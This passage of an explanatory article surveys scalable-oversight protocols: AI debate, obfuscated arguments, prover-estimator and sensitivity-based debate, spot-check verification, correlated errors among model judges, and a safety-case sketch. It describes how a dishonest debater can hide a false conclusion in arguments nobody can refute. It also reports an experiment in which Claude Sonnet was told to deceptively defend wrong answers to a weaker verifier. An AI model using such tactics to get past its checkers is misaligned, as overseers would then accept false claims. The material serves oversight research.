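In *Bounding Hallucinations*, a 2026 article from the company Aleph Alpha, Parcalabescu argues that a weak Morgana only makes the bound pessimistic. Under the original theorem, a weak Morgana can make the bound optimistic, because the tricks it misses lower the measured soundness error. Parcalabescu uses a stricter definition in which Arthur must decline to answer on Morgana's version, so a Morgana that leaves the evidence in place counts against Arthur. But a Morgana that removed the evidence and left nothing likely to make Arthur answer would still make Arthur look sounder than it is.

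The article also reports a test on the planning file for a German hydrogen pipeline, with 100 questions about whether the project met particular legal conditions. The file didn't settle 22 of them. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the game recognised 20 of the 22, and the same model trained without it recognised 11. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 16 and was the most accurate system overall, but it gave 15 wrong verdicts across the 100 questions, compared with 5 for the model trained with the game. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each system answered each question only once and the developer tested only one project's file.

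## How can a judge check an answer that rests on human judgment?

A long task can depend on thousands of human judgments, such as whether a pipeline project meets a legal condition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a contract drafted by a language model. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters, but paying a lawyer to read the whole contract for a single training label would be far too expensive. The lawyer needs to reach a reliable verdict on the whole contract after reading only a few passages.

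Theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, O. Given a question u, it returns O(u), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and nobody can inspect how it reached that answer. The provers may consult the oracle too. A language model does this by predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time. Theorists try to limit the number of questions that the verifier puts to real people.

### Why the classical proof fails

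The proof that IP = PSPACE turns a formula into a polynomial and evaluates it at random values such as 5,017. A verifier that has the formula can do this. But suppose part of the formula is O(u), a human oracle's answer to the question encoded by the bit string u, such as "Would a tenant understand clause 12?" The verifier then needs the oracle's answer when one of those bits is 5,017, which doesn't correspond to any question. A person could make up numbers, but they would almost certainly not fit a single low-degree polynomial, so the checks that catch lying provers would no longer work.

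In complexity theory, a result "relativizes" if it remains true when every party can query the same oracle. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, and it is false with a randomly chosen oracle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi quote the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which holds that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. That requirement is reasonable for claims that only a person can settle, but it is too strong for claims that a Lean kernel can check, since anyone can read the kernel's code.

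### Two provers who oppose each other

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way around the problem. Two AI systems, here Alice and Bob, argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The researchers proved that debate can handle every problem in PSPACE, and their proof relativizes.

PSPACE problems can be written as games. A typical problem asks whether there is an x₁ such that, for every y₁, there is an x₂ such that, for every y₂, and so on, a formula φ is true. Alice claims the answer is yes and chooses the x's, while Bob chooses the y's. Alice has a winning strategy if her claim is true; otherwise Bob has one. When they have finished, every variable is 0 or 1, and the judge evaluates φ once, at those values. Because the judge never has to evaluate φ at any other number, φ can include questions for a person to answer.

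For example, Alice might claim that for every reasonable objection a tenant could raise, the contract has a clause that answers it. Bob picks an objection, Alice picks a clause, and the lawyer judges only whether that clause answers that objection.

Completeness now means that an honest Alice wins against every possible Bob when the claim is true. Soundness means that an honest Bob wins against every possible Alice when the claim is false. This is weaker than classical soundness, where the verifier needs no help. It also sets no limit on the time the honest side needs to find its winning strategy, which could be exponential in the 2018 version.

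### Narrowing 1,024 steps to one

Many arguments allow a debate that takes much less work. Suppose a contract has 1,024 clauses and the question is how many of them a lawyer would consider unfair to the tenant. Alice says 37 and Bob says 36. Each has predicted the lawyer's verdict on every clause in order and kept a running count.

1. Alice states her count after clause 512, which is 19. Bob also has 19, so their disagreement must come from clauses 513 to 1,024.
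2. Alice states her count after clause 768, which is 31. Bob has 30, so the disagreement arises somewhere in clauses 513 to 768.
3. Eight more rounds halve the range to 128 clauses, then 64, and so on down to one.

After ten rounds, only one clause is left, say clause 701. Both debaters counted 28 unfair clauses before it, but Alice's count rises to 29 with it and Bob's stays at 28. The lawyer reads the clause and decides who is right.

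If Bob is the honest one, Alice's count is always right at the start of the remaining range and wrong at the end, so when the range shrinks to one clause, that clause must contain her mistake. If Alice is honest, all her counts are right, and she can defend any clause Bob steers the debate towards.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version. If a computation takes T steps and uses S units of memory, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, the verifier needs time proportional to S log T, and the number of human judgments is constant. They call such debates doubly efficient. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

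The contract example needs very little memory, because each debater only has to remember a position and a count. Comparing midpoints takes much more work when an argument keeps referring back to everything before it. Cross-examination solves this by letting the verifier question separate copies of a debater that can't see one another's answers. Alice writes out the whole argument, Bob names one faulty step, and the verifier looks up only that step and the parts it depends on.

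The system needs human judgments only during training. Once it is in use, the two models still debate, but no person takes part, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### When judges disagree

Two lawyers may judge the same clause differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the oracle's answer as random, with some probability of "yes". Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. Bob disputes her estimate, so the verifier asks a group of people. If the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters, Alice wins.

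Small errors in many such estimates can add up. The constant K measures how strongly they do. If no judgment's probability shifts by more than δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. The debate then needs a number of judgments proportional to K², so it saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

A constant number of judgments can still be very large. The printed protocol takes 192 · d² · log 100 samples of the disputed judgment, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, that is about 20 million samples. These constants are for the proof and aren't recommendations for practice, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues used different ones when they checked the theorem in Lean. But the theorem describes how the required work grows, and it doesn't show that any particular debate would be feasible.

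The larger restriction is that someone must be able to write out the complete argument in steps a patient person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a key requirement and limitation. An expert may be right for reasons that would take millions of such steps to write out.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Researchers had hoped that debaters could avoid writing everything out. Alice would split her claim into a few subclaims, Bob would pick the one he thought was false, Alice would split that one, and so on until a person could judge what was left. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests of this idea with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions.

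Researchers found several tricks that dishonest debaters could use, such as dodging questions and changing the meaning of an ambiguous word halfway through, and devised rules against them. They found no rule against obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the flawed step.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Alice and her opponent, Bob, can both run a fast test that shows it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it doesn't contain a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if neither debater can factor the number, he can only guess which. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten again, and so on, and the judge at the end will almost certainly check a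 range that really is empty.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat a debate, because a judge might learn to distrust arguments of that form. They are more worried about a method that works in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues as if it were true. If the answer is wrong and the debater uses ten independent subclaims of this kind, the chance that they are all true is 1 in 1,024. The debater has therefore almost certainly assumed something false, which makes a false conclusion easy to reach. But the debater doesn't know which subclaim is false, and so can't reveal it.

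The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can point to a mistake, because honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones. A dishonest critic can claim that a correct argument contains an error that is hard to find. In one honest physics argument with around 30 steps, the debaters' largest disagreement about a final step was whether it was 96% or about 100% certain. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater.

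This doesn't happen in the contract debate, because Bob has checked every clause and has his own count to compare with Alice's. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) traces the problem to the recursive splitting, which can produce subclaims that neither debater can settle. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a failure, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

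### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) turns that second condition into a protocol. Bob now only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
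2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains when she predicted the direction of the change and loses when she got it wrong.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. At the end a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses according to whether she named the direction of Bob's remaining error.

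Suppose Alice's claim requires 100 subclaims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says the claim is false and gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, and these estimates are consistent with each other. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, he is probably off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing.

But a dishonest Bob can make the same argument when all 100 subclaims are true. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, and an honest Alice can't gain much either. The protocol rejects both arguments because it has no way to distinguish them.

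An honest Alice needs a less fragile argument. Suppose 66 of the 99 studies of a drug found that it works, and she claims that most of them did. To deny this, Bob has to hold that at least 17 of those 66 studies did not find that it works. If he spreads his doubt evenly, the probability he gives for each study is off by at least 17/66, or about 26 percentage points, so Alice can pick any of them and win a substantial reward.

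Stability formalizes this difference. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are correlated. ρ is 100 for 100 subclaims that must all be true, and 66/17, or about 3.9, for the drug studies.

The definition was hard to get right. An earlier preprint used conditional probabilities in the definition, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are now coauthors.

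With d levels of splitting, the corrected theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions, provided that she can solve the subproblems and her decomposition is stable. It also shows that for any Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This soundness result doesn't require stability, so if no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true answer but won't systematically reward a false one.

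Bob's guaranteed strategy is only modestly larger than Alice's when she splits claims into very few parts. The bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is about 134 million for q = 9 and has 90 digits for 99 studies. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so Alice could still gain by lying about some of them.

Among its open problems, UK AISI also notes that the protocol no longer has the counterarguments that made the original debates informative, and that an honest Alice must estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pick.

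### A cost that depends on sensitivity

Another 2026 protocol, from Li and colleagues' *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removes the average over questions and gives Bob a simpler task. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random for the next round.

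Bob gives every subclaim a weight and picks each one with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Any group of subclaims whose reversal would change Alice's conclusion must have a combined weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is called the "fractional block sensitivity", and it equals the ρ of the previous protocol.

If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false subclaims would change the conclusion. These subclaims therefore have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which ones are false. The same reasoning applies at each of the d levels, so a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

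Each of the 66 favorable drug studies gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is again about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies were favorable, a single error would change the majority. Each of the 50 would need a weight of 1, and ρ would be 50.

Suppose Alice splits claims into 99 parts at each of three levels and ρ is at most 4. A complete check would require 970,299 human judgments. A debate requires one judgment and has a probability of at least 1/64 of exposing a false answer, so about 300 debates are enough to expose it with 99% probability.

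For every question, an honest Alice with low-sensitivity arguments always wins, and an honest Bob wins with high probability over enough repetitions. Neither has to adapt to what the other does, so training should be easier than for the previous protocol, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's in a complicated way.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, a checker that is right 90% of the time must ask at least 0.8 · ρ^d of those questions. The bound holds for any method that can query human judgment but cannot examine how it works.

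The contract debate shows how little this helps with fragile arguments. Each round splits a claim about a range of clauses into two halves that must both be right, so ρ is 2, and ten levels give 2^10 = 1,024. Bob finds the disputed clause in ten rounds if he has kept his own count, but if he can't tell which half is wrong, he has to repeat the debate on the order of a thousand times, which saves the lawyer no work compared with reading the whole contract.

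### One prover and spot checks

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi object to debate because it depends on a second AI. They point out that the two models must be equally capable, that training must give them a real reason to oppose each other, and that one of them must be truthful. The last condition worries them most because it assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and obfuscated arguments suggest that this isn't always true.

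The objection applies fully to the 2018 version and to doubly-efficient debate. It is weaker against Li and colleagues' protocol, where Bob follows a fixed rule and needs no knowledge of the subject. An ordinary program could in principle replace him, at least when there are few enough subclaims for it to compute the weights.

Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that a single prover can't handle every computation that consults an oracle. Suppose the answer is whether the number of "yes" verdicts among 10,000 unpredictable judgments is odd or even. One false verdict reverses the answer, and the other 9,999 verdicts don't reveal which one is false. To have a 99% chance of catching the false verdict, the verifier must check 99% of the judgments.

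Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore assume that the computation is ε-robust, which means that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgments are wrong. To get a false result accepted, a prover then has to falsify more than that fraction, and random checks will probably hit one of the false ones. Their simplest protocol works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and writes down every question and its predicted human answer.
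2. It commits to this list cryptographically, as in the locked boxes of the graph-colouring example, so that it can't change an entry later.
3. It proves to the verifier that the computation, run with the listed answers, asks exactly the listed questions and gives the claimed result.
4. The verifier opens 2/ε random entries and puts those questions to a person.

Step 3 avoids the problem with polynomials. Once the answers are fixed in a list, the rest of the computation no longer consults an oracle, so the classical techniques apply to it again and a human needs to check only the answers.

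If ε is 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. A prover that falsified more than 1% of the entries escapes detection with probability at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. With 700 questions, that probability falls below one in a thousand.

The cryptography makes this an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give versions that are sound against every prover. In these, when later questions depend on earlier answers, a prover could adjust its earlier answers to suit the later checks. To prevent this, the prover must send short checksums of its answers at the start. In the table, 2^(−σ) is the soundness error, k is the number of stages in which questions depend on earlier answers, and "about" means up to constant and logarithmic factors.

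| Assumption | Sound against | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known in advance | Every prover | About σ/ε |
| Robust, questions asked in k stages | Every prover | About σk/ε |
| Robust, questions in any order | Efficient provers | About 1/ε |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Efficient provers | 1 |

Li and colleagues show that robustness limits sensitivity, since an ε-robust computation has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. Their own condition is more flexible because Bob can check the important subclaims more often. The single prover needs no opponent, but someone must supply the full program for the computation in advance.

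Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn isn't worth much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. These methods won't work for a contract that is acceptable only if each of its 1,000 clauses is. If five people judge every clause, three false answers about the same clause, out of 5,000 answers in total, still change the result. So ε has to be below 0.06%, and the verifier would need more than 3,000 judgments, whereas a lawyer reading the contract once would make 1,000. The method is much better suited to a question such as whether at least 90% of the clauses are clear, as long as the true share isn't close to 90%.

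### When the oracle is a polynomial

The protocol in the last row of the table drops the robustness assumption and needs only one oracle query, but the oracle O must be a low-degree polynomial that the parties can evaluate at any point. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all its questions and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point z and checks that F(z) = O(G(z)).

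If even one answer is false, F and O(G) are different polynomials. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, they agree at no more than 100 million points. If the verifier chooses from 2^128 points, its chance of missing the false answer is at most about 3 in 10^31.

This doesn't help with human judgment, since a person still can't answer a question whose bits have been replaced by numbers like 5,017. Chen, Kalai and Xi have databases in mind, because a standard construction extends any table of yes-or-no entries to a low-degree polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone trustworthy has to process the whole database to answer the verifier's single query. Chen, Kalai and Xi present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

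### What experiments have tested

Experiments with language models have mostly used looser debates than the theorems do. Li and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 as some evidence that debate helps certain limited model judges check other models' answers.

Training models to debate brought a similarly modest benefit in Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiment, where letting the verifier ask questions worked better. DeepSeek's maths training was far more successful, but it only loosely counts as debate.

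None of these results tests the conditions that the newer theorems depend on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave building their rules into language model training to future work. Chen, Kalai and Xi call experiments an important next step, including a study of which realistic tasks are robust. The evidence for obfuscated arguments comes mainly from human debaters. It shows that people can construct such arguments about physics, but not how often trained models would do so.

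### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list four claims that a developer would have to defend:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
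3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

The debate theorems mainly concern the second claim. To support the first, a developer would need evidence that neither debater could do much better with an untried strategy. Good results against familiar opponents don't provide that evidence. In a summary, UK AISI calls for "exploration guarantees", good human input, and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

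The fourth claim depends on how people use the system. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for a model that drafts contracts, if people can correct the mistakes later, but it isn't acceptable for a model that makes thousands of decisions when any one of them could do irreversible harm. UK AISI therefore says the approach would be sufficient only in low-stakes settings.

The theorems assume good human input. Irving (2025) explains in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* that they start from a full review that would give a safe answer if anyone had the resources to carry it out. Debate and spot checks only reduce the work that review requires. A robust computation can tolerate a few mistaken judgments, but if most lawyers misunderstand a common type of clause in the same way, both a reading of the entire contract and the protocol would produce the wrong verdict.

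## Does repeated questioning reduce errors when the checker is a model or a person?

Most people who use a language model have no specially trained verifier, but they can question an answer, ask a second model to look for flaws, or run the same check several times. Repetition reduces errors in the graph protocol because the verifier flips a new coin each time. But a model or a person who checks the same answer again may repeat the same mistake.

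### The arithmetic of five rounds

Suppose a checker misses the flaw in a false claim 30% of the time. If its misses are independent, the probability that it misses the flaw in all five rounds of questioning is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%.

Now suppose that 10% of false claims lie in a blind spot, where the checker misses the flaw every time, and that it misses 22% of the other flaws in any one round. It still misses about 30% of all false claims in a single round, so a one-round test can't distinguish the two checkers. But after five rounds this one still misses 10.05%, and more rounds can't bring that below 10%.

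False alarms add up too. If each round wrongly faults a true claim 5% of the time, independently, and a claim has to pass all five, the checker rejects about 23% of true claims. A voting threshold tolerates a few false alarms, at a price:

| Reject the claim if | False claims accepted, independent misses | False claims accepted, 10% blind spot | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 rounds reports a flaw | 0.24% | 10.05% | 22.6% |
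| At least 2 of 5 do | 3.1% | 10.9% | 2.3% |
| At least 3 of 5 do | 16.3% | 16.9% | 0.1% |

If misses are independent, lowering the rejection threshold from two reports to one removes more than nine-tenths of the false acceptances. With the blind spot, the same change lowers the false acceptance rate by less than one percentage point and still raises the rejection rate for true claims by 20 points. The best threshold therefore depends on how the errors are related, which cannot be inferred from single-round error rates. Dependence can also reduce the number of true claims rejected. If the same 5% of true claims fail every time, requiring five passes rejects only those 5%.

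Repetition also needs a check that passes true claims more often than false ones. If each round passes 60% of both kinds, five rounds pass about 8% of both, and the accepted claims are no more reliable than before.

### How dependent models' errors are

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had models check the same proof many times and compared voting rules. Results improved steadily with more checks when any reported flaw was enough to reject the proof, but barely improved under a majority vote. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding flaws. If each check independently finds a certain flaw 30% of the time, a majority of five checks finds it only 16% of the time, while at least one of the five finds it 83% of the time. Barkallah and colleagues also treat a single reported flaw as enough to reject in their block-by-block checks.

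The errors of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, appear to have been far from independent. On 300 proofs for Olympiad-level problems, a single check accepted 92% of the correct ones. If the errors had been independent, requiring all twelve checks to accept would have rejected about 62% of the correct proofs. But twelve checks scored 0.87 on a measure that combines the share of correct proofs accepted with the share of flawed proofs rejected, which would have been impossible if they had rejected much more than a quarter of the correct ones. The checks must therefore have wrongly rejected the same proofs repeatedly.

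Some of those alarms were justified. Huang and colleagues read 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct but GPT-5-mini had rejected, and judged that 10 contained a critical error. For a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense. The strict rule therefore does much less harm with a good checker than with a poor one.

Varying the check also gave nearly the same score, 0.85, with a fifth of the computation. The model first read the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stopped once it found an error. Looking closely at one part can expose a flaw that another reading of the whole proof would miss.

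Using several different models is another way to vary the check. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence this buys. If k checkers' errors have an average correlation of φ, the checkers are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models like them could never raise this above 2.6.

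The panel's majority was right on 72% of the items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent voters with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and the two with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

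Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six independent votes. That estimate is probably too high, because the people's own majority defined the right answer. The sentences were also chosen to include many that people disagree on, so the figure of 2.2 may not apply to proofs or code. However, in a separate test where the models chose the better of two responses, the dependence between their votes was similar.

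Correcting the answers after each check doesn't necessarily shrink the checker's blind spot. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that when a model trains on a fixed verifier's corrections, the errors the verifier can detect become rarer, while the ones it can't detect remain.

### Two untrained models in conversation

In the protocol that Sedoc and colleagues tested, the prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five subclaims. The verifier doesn't know the right answer. It can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest subclaim. After a challenge, the prover replies and may change its answer. If the verifier reaches no decision within 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it.

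One question was how to design a test kit for a retrovirus, which stores its genes as RNA. The prover wrote that RNA must be converted to DNA before sequencing. The verifier objected that some modern machines read RNA directly. The prover conceded this but replied that conversion was the standard, validated method, and the verifier accepted. The verifier had to know something about sequencing to raise that objection.

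The table covers 198 expert-level questions from GPQA Diamond, in biology, physics and chemistry, and 513 from Humanity's Last Exam, in many subjects. "Accepted" means accepted without a change of answer, and "the rest" includes rejected answers and answers that the prover changed. The last two columns come from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a September 2026 paper by the same researchers, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc.

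| Questions | Prover / verifier | Accepted answers that were right | The rest that were right | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 4% | 54% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 57% |
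| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 37.1% | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 37% | 73% |

For the Claude and GPT pairs on GPQA, answers the verifier accepted were more likely to be correct than those it rejected. The Gemini prover was right so often that most of the answers its verifier rejected were also correct, and the small difference in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers could be due to chance.

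On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap collapsed for the two weaker pairs. Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's wrong answers than of its right ones. The reversal could be chance, but there is no evidence that the answers Haiku accepted were more likely to be right than those it rejected. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognized and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. With these error rates, requiring acceptance in three independent runs would lower the share of accepted answers that were right from 15% to about 10%.

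(The figures for Opus and Sonnet are less certain. The September paper omits them because the saved records don't show whether the prover changed its answer.)

The strongest pair kept a gap of 28 points, although its verifier accepted more than a third of the wrong first answers. The gap was 49 points in mathematics. It was reversed in engineering, but that category had only 25 questions.

There is little evidence that additional questioning reduces errors. Sedoc and colleagues report two sets of results for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA. In one, forcing the verifier to issue at least one challenge raised the accuracy of accepted answers from 84.2% to 89.9%. In the other, which the table uses, it fell from 93.5% to 91.1%. They also gave the Gemini prover a much stronger verifier and up to six attempts per question. The system then accepted 75% of answers instead of 57%, but the accuracy of accepted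 answers stayed at 97.3%.

A simpler method did about as well. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and kept only the unanimous answers, which covered 72% of the questions and were right 91.5% of the time. The version with a forced challenge covered 65% of the questions and was right on 89.9% of those. The two methods made partly different mistakes, so combining them helped, and answers that both approved were right 96.3% of the time. The questioning flagged 8 of the 12 questions on which Sonnet was unanimous but wrong.

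In the September paper, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also tested deliberate deception. They told Sonnet the right answer to each GPQA question and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6%), and 18 (9%) when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defense. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, although there were only 47 of those. A likely reason is that the deliberate errors covered every question, including ones Haiku could answer itself, while honest mistakes occur mostly on questions that are hard for both models.

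### A fallible person as the verifier

Most of the September paper is a mathematical model of a person who questions a language model and may make mistakes checking the replies. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a language model has written a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, for example that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. In each round, the organizer picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.

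Three numbers describe a round:

- **q** is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- **c** is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly.
- **a** is the lowest probability that the language model gives an adequate reply when the claim is true.

In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake. A false claim therefore passes a round with probability at most

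q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person tracks the accumulated evidence for a claim with a score, M, which starts at 1. Each passed check raises M by dividing it by q̄, which is less than 1. The person accepts the claim once M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. They reject it if any check fails or if they run out of rounds first. In a majority vote, by contrast, passes in other rounds could outweigh a failure.

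The score M starts at 1 and has to reach 20 to limit the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%. If the claim is false, each round divides M by q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise sets it to zero, so M never rises on average. Since M also can't go negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This soundness result holds however the language model adapts its replies.

A true claim is sure to pass if, in every round, the model replies adequately (probability a) and the person checks correctly (probability c). If n passes are enough for acceptance, the probability of accepting a true claim, called completeness, is at least (ac)^n. Longer reviews lower both this bound and the bound on accepting false claims. A review must therefore be long enough to guard against false claims and short enough to be fair to true ones, and sometimes no length meets both requirements.

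### What replaces independence

Both results require the bounds to hold in every round, regardless of what happened earlier, including mistakes that nobody noticed. Neither assumes that the rounds are independent.

The checker with the 10% blind spot shows how demanding this is. It misses 30% of false claims in the first round, 48% of those that reach the second, and 98% of those that reach the fifth, because by then nearly all of them are in the blind spot. The bounds also have to hold for each false claim separately. For a claim in the blind spot, q̄ would have to be 1, so a passed check would add no evidence.

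The schedule review avoids a blind spot in its choice of questions by drawing at random from a complete list. If there is a conflict, at least one of the J requirements fails, and each draw finds a failed requirement with probability at least 1/J, so q is 1 − 1/J. But when the list is long, each passed check is weak evidence. Ten sessions produce 100 requirements. If the organizer checks correctly 90% of the time, it takes 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. By then, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is below one in a trillion. Going through the whole list once would take only 100 checks.

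The guarantee is weaker still when the organizer follows up suspicions. If the organizer draws at random in only one round in five and uses the rest to pursue anything odd in the conversation, the number of passes needed rises to 1,663. The follow-up questions may well find conflicts, but nobody has a bound on how often they do.

The method suits claims where every error shows up in many places. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, using arithmetic modulo 101. The verifier multiplies both sides by a random list of zeros and ones, and a wrong product passes this test at most half the time. With their assumed values for a and c, five rounds accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time (the target is 5%) and a true claim at least 91.1% of the time (the target is 90%). Four rounds miss the first target, and six miss the second.

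In the same example, a person who multiplies the matrices in full has a false-acceptance bound of 6.2%, so five small checks work better than one complete check. However, this result depends on the value Zhang and colleagues chose for the mental demand of the full multiplication. If that value is halved, the bound falls to 3.4% and the single check meets both targets too.

### The missing human experiment

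Neither paper's experiments included people. The simulations with language models don't test the theorems, because the verifier model chose its own questions, drew nothing at random and computed no score. They show how two particular models behave in conversation, but can't be used to find a value for c.

Measuring c in people would be hard. The bound has to hold for the individual reviewer in every round, including the last one, when they are tired, so an average success rate isn't enough. It also has to hold against a language model whose replies are accurate but worded so that they are hard to check.

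Earlier studies with people give reasons for caution. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In a 2023 study that Zhang and colleagues also cite, people questioned a single adviser who sometimes had to defend a wrong answer. Many of the questioners' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The contractors in OpenAI's timed study could not ask questions.

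Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment with three groups with the same claims, tools and total time. The first group would check each claim as a whole, the second would work through small checks with all the evidence provided, and the third would do the same small checks but ask the model for evidence as they needed it. Comparing the first two groups would measure the value of smaller checks, and comparing the last two would measure the value of being able to ask for evidence.

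## Can a model's owner prove claims about the whole model?

A self-proving model proves one answer at a time. A buyer or a regulator usually wants to know about the model as a whole, for example whether it answers 95% of customers' questions correctly. That claim is about an average over more questions than anyone can check, so the verifier has to draw samples, and every guarantee must allow for sampling error. The natural prover is the model's owner, who has the computing power and the data and benefits when others believe the claim.

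### Is the model close to the best available?

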